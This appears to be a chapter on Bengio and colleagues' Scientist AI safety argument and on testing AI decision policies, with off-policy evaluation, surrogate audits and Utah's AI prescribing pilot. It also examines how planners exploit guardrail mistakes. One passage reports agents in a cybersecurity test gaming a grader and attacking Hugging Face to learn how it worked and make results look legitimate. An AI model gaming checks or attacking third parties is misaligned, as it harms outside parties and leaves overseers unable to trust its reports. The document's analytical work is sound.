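Untrained predictors with random weights can be grouped by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most R × C, or one in a million.

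The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

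Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters a great deal. A predictor that wrongly believes emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages because of that one belief. If 1% of predictors held that belief, 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are can break down if predictors can easily vary in harmful ways without much change in loss.

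The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The formal version relies on symmetry. If future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, and a predictor is changed to match, training must treat the changed predictor in the same way as the original. In one example, forecasts influence whether a marker moves left or right along a line. A predictor that treats the two directions symmetrically can't steer the marker to a point five steps to the right of wherever it starts, but could still steer it to the centre. The protection is weaker for real events, such as an election between two candidates with different records, because swapping the outcomes changes much else about the future.

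Nobody can compute R or C directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim. Random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's, so the low-loss groups, which matter most, are the hardest to sample.

The theorem measures harm by the Bayesian probabilities, which may be wrong if the records contain too little information about a danger. The wider argument also requires a neutral prior, data that nobody has selected to cause harm, and a guardrail that would be adequate over a whole deployment if the predictor were perfect. The stated exclusions include errors due to limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues specify what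 the software that rewrites the data must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

Bengio and colleagues also respond to the objection that the predictor might never learn to answer questions about facts, because most records outside mathematics and science are claims. They reply that the Explainer must consider "x is true" as a possible reason whenever someone asserts x, and that one fact can explain many people's statements at once. They say this premise needs testing. Another objection is that a predictor might contain information it doesn't report. People can check the Explainer's reasons because it has to put them into words, but Bengio and colleagues accept that beliefs it never puts into words could remain hidden. They argue that such beliefs could lead to harm only by producing the kind of coordinated errors that R is meant to count.

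### Choosing models by their record

Developers normally try several versions of a model and keep the one that works best. This can favour models that steer outcomes, even if training never rewarded steering. Suppose a news group uses an honest model that forecasts a 60% chance of petrol shortages in one town, and an overconfident model that always forecasts 100% in a similar town. After a year of weekly forecasts, the overconfident model will have the lower squared error about three times in four, so an editor who keeps the model with the better record will usually keep the one whose forecasts cause more shortages.

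Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid choosing between versions by the errors they make after deployment, and allow comparisons only on fixed data. This would work for the news group. Shortages happened in 30% of weeks before either model was in use, and on records from that period the honest model's average error would be 0.30 and the overconfident model's 0.70.

A few such choices would add limited risk. Picking one of n independently trained versions raises the chance of getting a dangerous one by a factor of at most n. If each version has a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, choosing among 1,000 raises it to one in a million at most. The factors multiply if developers make 1,000 variants of the chosen version and choose again, so in the worst case three rounds could make a dangerous result certain.

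The ban is also hard to enforce outside the laboratory. Customers will compare rival predictors by how well they seem to work, and companies whose products lose may copy those that win. For this reason, Hudson lists economic competition as one of the routes to steering. Within the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues let developers add records of what happened after deployment to the data for a later training run. This doesn't reward steering, but it can still move forecasts towards a harmful fixed point.

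### Searching for actions the guardrail approves

An agent that proposes actions to a guardrail tends to find the guardrail's mistakes, for the same reason that an optimizer finds overrated actions. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful but have the highest payoffs. The guardrail approves all the safe actions and wrongly approves each harmful one with a 1% chance, independently of the others. At least one harmful action gets through 63% of the time, and the planner then picks a harmful action because those have the highest payoffs. Reducing the guardrail's error rate to 0.01% lowers the chance of a harmful choice to 1%, but considering 100 times as many actions, with the same share harmful, raises it to 63% again.

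Bengio and colleagues prove that if the predictor approaches the Bayesian probabilities on the questions the system normally receives, overconfident answers to those questions become rare. They acknowledge that a predictor with limited training may still be overconfident on unusual questions. A planner's proposals are not a typical sample of questions, and the theorem does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor.

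Current agents look for ways past checks. Lu and Bengio describe a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which AI agents found a way to calculate the answers without carrying out the required exploits. The agents expected an automated grader to examine their activity records. About 700 agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate. The grader checked only whether the answers were correct and did not examine the records.

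Small risks can also add up. Suppose a harm has a 0.1% chance, and the guardrail approves 100 actions that each raise its log-odds by 0.05. The chance of harm rises to about 13%, although no single action looked dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that checking each release separately doesn't make the whole deployment safe, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases.

The planner can also exploit gaps in the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They note that their own definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis, so it doesn't have to be perfect to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. But a planner that treats the guardrail as a constraint will tend to find plans that cause harms the definition omits. Lu and Bengio recommend combining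 the predictor with independent checks, restricted permissions and human approval for some decisions. These measures help most when they don't miss the same problems as the predictor.

### Honest forecasts of harmful outcomes

An honest forecast can still cause harm. The petrol site's 60% forecast is accurate, but it doubles the frequency of shortages. A predictor with no goals would be just as likely to produce that forecast as one with the goal of causing shortages.

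The guardrail could prevent this only if its designers had listed shortages as a harm. It would then withhold the forecast, because publishing would raise the log-odds of a shortage by 1.25. Withholding can also do harm, for instance when the forecast is a flood warning. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious choice, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

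When several forecasts would come true, someone has to choose among them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could be made without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. In the bank example, that would be the 60% forecast, which makes a run more likely than not. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to pick the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would be the 10% forecast. This seems clearly better for the bank's customers. It is also a deliberate choice of outcome, under a rule that people can inspect and change.

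Another option in the 2025 proposal is to forecast what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect. The petrol forecast would then be 30%, but if the site published it and drivers believed it, shortages would happen in 45% of weeks. The forecast would be an honest answer to a hypothetical question, and drivers would need to know that it wasn't a forecast of the coming week.

### Will systems that act win anyway?

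Even a safe predictor would do little good if everyone preferred agents. Convenience alone can create that preference, as it did when the operators of Google's cooling system tired of carrying out its recommendations by hand. A company that keeps people involved in decisions has to pay them and wait for them, so a competitor that removes them can work faster and more cheaply.

Agents may also become more capable because they act. Bengio and colleagues describe the objection that competitive systems must run experiments, gather information, ask questions and adapt as they go. Training on the results of a model's own actions also corrects some of the errors of pure imitation. On this view, a developer who starts with a predictor will face pressure to make it more agentic at every stage, first by giving it tools, then by letting it choose how to use them, and finally by training it on how well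 its actions turn out.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can do these things without a goal-directed predictor. For example, an engineer can find one faulty part among 1,024 in ten tests by testing half of the remaining suspects together each time. A predictor can estimate how informative each test would be, and the scaffold or a person can carry it out. In their proposal, the predictor may use tools only to improve its answer to the current question. Developers may not train it on the effects of its actions, because the safety argument would then no longer apply.

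Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Yoshua Bengio for a podcast, writes that the biggest practical objection to Bengio's Scientist AI used to be that "the world wants agents". Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This answers the claim that prediction can't support useful action better than it answers the concern about competition. Critics say the leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it would also run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

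The design might add to the delay, because it calls for training the predictor from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained this way could in principle match a language model at predicting text, but they haven't tested this. As of November 2026, LawZero was still building the system.

A predictor used as a guardrail for other companies' agents would avoid part of the competition, since it would only have to evaluate their proposals. But it would have to evaluate them well enough to identify the harmful ones, which gets harder as the agents become more capable. Companies would also have to accept the guardrail's refusals when a competitor's agent, with a weaker guardrail or none, could go ahead.

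## Testing a model before it is allowed to act

A company needs to know how well a guardrail for its agents works before relying on it, and the same is true of any model that will approve loans or treat patients. Past records are enough to test a model's forecasts, because they contain the outcomes it should have predicted. They are less informative about how well a model would make decisions, because the recorded outcomes followed from decisions someone else made.

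Evidence about a policy comes in five main forms, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. *Held-out accuracy* is how well the model predicts cases kept back from training.
2. *Simulated decisions* are what the model predicts would have happened if the policy had handled past cases.
3. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the policy's results from real outcomes recorded under another policy.
4. *A randomized trial* compares real outcomes under the new policy and the old one, with chance deciding which cases each one handles.
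5. *Staged deployment* is real use that expands as results come in.

Held-out accuracy may not carry over to another site. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. In simulated decisions, the same model is used to select the decisions and to score them, so the winner's curse inflates the result. Staged deployment can reveal problems that appear only at scale or after many months, but it provides better evidence than a trial only if some cases stay on the old policy for comparison.

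### Reusing old records

The standard method of off-policy evaluation is *inverse propensity weighting*. It gives each past case a weight of

(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy took it),

then multiplies each outcome by its weight and averages over all cases. The bottom number is the *propensity*. Cases in which the old policy happened to do something the new policy favours count for more, and cases the new policy would have handled differently count for less.

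Suppose a clinic has been phoning a random 20% of its patients to remind them of appointments and texting the rest. It now wants to phone everyone over 65 and text everyone else. It has records of 1,000 patients.

| Age | Reminder | Patients | Attended | Weight | Attended × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | Call | 100 | 80 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 400 |
| Over 65 | Text | 400 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 or under | Call | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
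| 65 or under | Text | 400 | 280 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 350 |

Estimated attendance is 75% under the new policy, compared with 66% under the old one. The standard error of the 9-point difference is about 4 points, so there is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but its size is uncertain. A variant called *doubly robust* estimation uses the weights only to correct a model's predictions. It would halve the standard error here if the predictions were accurate, and it would still be right on average if they were poor, because the clinic knows the propensities exactly.

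The method fails when the new policy takes actions that the old one rarely or never took. If the clinic had phoned only 1% of patients, it would have about five calls to older patients, each with a weight of 100. One more missed appointment among those five would lower the estimate by 10 points, and the standard error would be about 20 points. If the clinic had never phoned anyone, every older patient would have a weight of zero and the formula would give 35%, as though none of them had turned up.

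This problem is much worse for sequences of decisions, because the weights from each step are multiplied together. If the old policy took the new policy's preferred action half the time at each step, only about one record in 1,000 would match the new policy for ten steps in a row. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, old records may contain no usable evidence.

Weighting also requires knowing why the old policy made its choices. If receptionists had phoned the patients they remembered as forgetful, and the records didn't mention forgetfulness, weighting would make phone calls look less effective than they are.

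Finally, the clinic should choose a policy on one set of patients and grade it on another. Suppose it tries 20 policies that are no better than the old one, and each estimate has an independent error of about 4 points. The policy with the best estimate will look about 7.5 points better than the old one on the patients used to choose it.

### Choosing a policy that can pass the test

A good policy can fail such a test because the records contain too little evidence about it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, suggest taking the test into account when choosing the policy. They score each policy by its expected improvement over current practice and by its expected *z-score*, the improvement divided by its standard error. A z-score above 1.96 usually counts as statistically significant.

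They work out which policies offer the best combinations of the two. With a single treatment, these policies start from current practice and shift each person's chance of being treated in proportion to

(effect of the treatment on that person) / (variance of the estimate of that effect),

stopping when the chance reaches 0 or 100%. Until someone reaches a limit, larger shifts increase the improvement and the standard error equally, so the z-score stays the same. After that, any further improvement lowers the z-score.

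Suppose a clinic has two groups of 400 patients, and treatment raises everyone's health score by 2 points. Past patients had a 50% chance of treatment. Scores have a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 40 in group B, and the clinic records each score as its difference from the overall average.

| Policy | Treated in A | Treated in B | Average gain | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 50% | 50% | 0 | – |
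| Most provable | 100% | 53% | 0.53 | 2.06 |
| Largest expected gain | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The policy whose improvement is easiest to prove barely changes treatment in group B. A patient whose chance of treatment stays the same has a weight of 1, so their outcome cancels out of the comparison and adds no noise. The policy in effect removes group B from the test, because that group's scores vary too much to prove anything.

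The method's main drawback is that few patients in group B gain anything from the new policy, even though they would benefit from treatment just as much as those in group A. This makes the policy more attractive as a first step than as a final one. It still treats some of group B at random, which continues to provide the evidence needed to justify treating the rest.

Bastani and colleagues tried the method on a trial in which a US pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages, or none, to encourage flu vaccination. They trained a model on part of the data and evaluated policies on the other 203,429 patients. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the best forecast would increase the vaccination rate by 20%. The estimate from inverse propensity weighting was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

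| Policy | Patients always given the same option | Overlap with the trial's random assignment | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast for each patient | 100% | 4.5% | 3.5%, not significant |
| Less cautious alternative | 47% | 7.4% | about 3.5%, significant at the 95% level |
| More cautious alternative | 0% | 36.1% | about half as much, significant at the 99% level |

With 23 messages to choose from, a policy that always picks the same one for a given patient matches the trial's random choice less than 5% of the time, which leaves most of the data unused. A policy that spreads its choice over several good messages uses more of the data. The significance levels may be somewhat too favorable, because the researchers seem to have picked the two alternative policies by their results on the test patients. They recommend fixing one policy in advance.

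Another simulation assigned refugees to cities that could each take a limited number of people. When cities made no difference to anyone's chance of finding work, no policy passed the test. When cities made a small difference, the policy with the best forecasts failed the test, while the new method found policies with similar gains that were significant at the 99% level. These results assume that the propensities are known, as they are in a randomized trial. It is still unclear how well the method works when researchers have to estimate them.

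### A trial of the whole policy

A randomized trial doesn't need weights, and it measures the policy as people carry it out. If receptionists are too busy to make the calls, a trial will show a smaller benefit, but the clinic's old records would not.

The main difficulty with trials is the number of people they need. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a trial needs about 400 patients in each group if attendance rises from 66% to 75%, and about 35,000 in each if it rises only to 67%. Off-policy evaluation is therefore useful for choosing which few policies to test in a trial. A trial can also mislead if people affect one another, as with the traffic app that worked until most drivers had it. Randomizing whole towns instead of individual drivers would show the effect of wide adoption, but it requires many towns.

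### Auditing what the search picks

A laboratory searching through thousands of designs can't test each one. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study when a surrogate model's score can replace a real test. They used three tasks where the true score of every candidate was available, including a set of 15,625 neural-network designs, so they could check exactly how good each surrogate's choices were.

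Testing a surrogate on a random sample of candidates can be very misleading, because the share it badly overrates may differ greatly from how often its top-rated candidate is overrated. On one task, two surrogates built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. When each was used to select the highest-rated of 1,000 candidates, the first never selected an overrated one and the second always did. In general, if a surrogate overrates 1% of candidates, the one it rates highest out of 100 could be overrated up to 63% of the time.

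Ma and Zhao's audit tests the surrogate the way the laboratory will use it. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, selects the one the surrogate ranks highest, tests it for real, and repeats. If 300 top-ranked candidates in a row succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of future top-ranked candidates will fail. With 120 rounds, a version of this audit predicted the losses from relying on a surrogate much better than R², the usual measure of accuracy. Its rank correlation with those losses was between 0.80 and 0.94, while that of R² fell as low as 0.33.

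A surrogate that passes an audit receives a *license*, a guarantee about its future choices. The amount of auditing required depends on the guarantee. The figures below come from simulated tasks with pools of 100 candidates.

| Promise about the surrogate's favourite | Real tests needed for the audit |
|---|---|
| It is seldom worth much less than forecast | about 250 |
| It usually reaches a stated minimum value | about 250 |
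| It is seldom much worse than the best in the pool | about 6,000 |

The last guarantee requires so many tests because any of the other 99 candidates might have been better. To keep the overall failure rate below 10%, the audit has to show that a random candidate beats the favourite by a wide margin less than 0.1% of the time. That takes about 3,000 rounds, each with two real tests.

For the neural-network designs, a license promising a minimum value took 120 tests. Searching with the licensed surrogate then found designs in the top 1% with 25 times fewer real tests than random search. For a project that needs 100 such designs, the reduction is 14 times once training and auditing the surrogate are included. A smarter search without a surrogate would also beat random search, so the surrogate's real advantage is probably smaller.

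Conformal prediction, which calibrates a model on held-back cases, did badly in the same setting. With 120 random tests, it produced minimum values that should have failed at most 20% of the time, but for some surrogates they failed for up to 99% of the favourites. The audited minimum values failed at most 15% of the time.

A license applies to one trained model and one source of candidates, so it expires when either changes. Ma and Zhao took licensed surrogates and changed the images that the neural networks had to classify. Repeating the 120-test audit gave a valid new license in all 24 cases. The surrogate's own predictions can't replace those tests. Ma and Zhao construct an example in which a system that counts its predictions as measurements becomes certain of the wrong answer without running any tests.

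Their guarantees cover choosing one design at a time, and can also cover choosing between complete policies if the laboratory tests each policy by running it. Guaranteeing that a change to one step improves an agent's whole sequence of actions remains an open problem, because an error at that step can spoil the later ones.

### The Utah acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the pilot would have three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to select from a short list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

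The short list of options limits the damage from a bad choice and leaves an optimizer few forecast errors to exploit. It doesn't prevent mistakes with unfamiliar patients, such as someone whose rash only looks like acne.

| Stage | Physician review | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approval before each prescription | Unsuitable prescriptions, before they do harm | Slow or rare side effects, and mistakes physicians also make |
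| Next 500 or so | Every case, after the prescription | Repeated errors and common side effects | Harm that occurs before the review |
| After that | A sample of cases | A rise in common errors | Rare errors that patients don't notice |

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports more details from the company. Two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. In the third stage, physicians review 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a clinician. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes one physician in the first stage and weekly rather than monthly samples in the third.

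Requiring physicians to agree with the system on at least 95 of 100 patients is a reasonable test for common errors. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass only about 6% of the time. But physicians who see the system's proposal first may be inclined to accept it, so the test would be stronger if they wrote their own prescription before looking. The severity of the disagreements also matters, since one dangerous prescription is more worrying than five trivial differences.

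The safety target is a weak test for rare harm. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If the roughly 600 patients in the first two stages have none, it could still be as high as 0.5%. The third-stage sample is even weaker at detecting errors that nobody reports. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerously wrong, a 10% sample would miss all twelve errors in a year about 28% of the time.

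None of these targets shows whether patients do better than they would have with ordinary care. Acne often improves or gets worse without treatment, so measuring the benefit would require a comparison group. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, also had no robust evidence of benefit after about three months, because most of the outcome measures were due in later phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents in that period and rated the disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. At that point, a clinician still had to approve every prescription.

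Utah has also given Nolla a reason to look for problems itself. Its agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires a plan for monitoring risks and forbids terms of service that disclaim liability for medical harm.

### What to watch after release

Monitoring is most useful when it compares outcomes with those of similar cases under the old policy. Accuracy can rise because a policy does harm, so it can't replace this comparison. Comparing outcomes before and after a model is deployed is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after courts adopted risk scores, but say the effects of such changes are hard to separate from those of wider reforms.

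A permanent comparison group avoids this problem. If the clinic has 10,000 appointments a month and keeps a random 5% of patients on the old reminders, the standard error of the monthly difference in attendance is about 2 points. The clinic would clearly see a 9-point advantage every month, and would notice if it disappeared. The comparison group also keeps adding randomly chosen calls and texts to the records, which the clinic can use to evaluate its next policy. But some patients continue to get the worse reminder. When the outcome is serious, only a smaller or temporary comparison group may be justifiable.

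A change in the actions a model chooses is visible immediately, though the outcomes of those actions can take years to arrive. If a lender's approval rate jumps from 60% to 75% in a week, either the applicants have changed or something has gone wrong with the model. The lender can't tell which from the jump alone, but has good reason to investigate before the first borrowers default.

The owner should also compare forecasts with results for the actions the policy selected. The lender in the first example approved 50 applicants with a forecast default risk of 10% and a true risk of 20%. It would expect five defaults among them and see about ten, an error that an average over all applicants would have hidden. If the forecasts were right, ten or more defaults would happen only about 2% of the time, so even this small group would provide a clear warning.

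### When the system should not decide

A system should pass a case to a person when the information that person could find is worth more than the cost of asking. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 15% risk of default, but the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. Approving the loan earns $400 if the risk is 10% and loses $200 if it is 20%, for an average gain of $100. An analyst who could find out the true risk would approve the loan only if the risk were 10%, for an average gain of $200. Referring the application is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than the $100 difference.

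If the forecast were 5% and the true risk were equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the uncertainty would be just as large, but the lender should approve the loan either way. A rule that refers every uncertain case to the analyst would waste time on this one.

This calculation works only if the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is sound. The estimate may be wrong for an applicant unlike any in the records, or for a loan on terms the lender has never offered. A person should decide such cases, whatever the model's stated confidence. A person should also make the decisions after a model is retrained, until it has passed a new audit.

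Referral also requires someone who can do better than the system. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, and clinicians take over if the treatment isn't working or the patient needs a drug that isn't applied to the skin. Referrals can become less useful when there are too many. Liu and colleagues warn that the sepsis model, which raised alerts on nearly one in five hospital patients, could tire staff and weaken any benefit.
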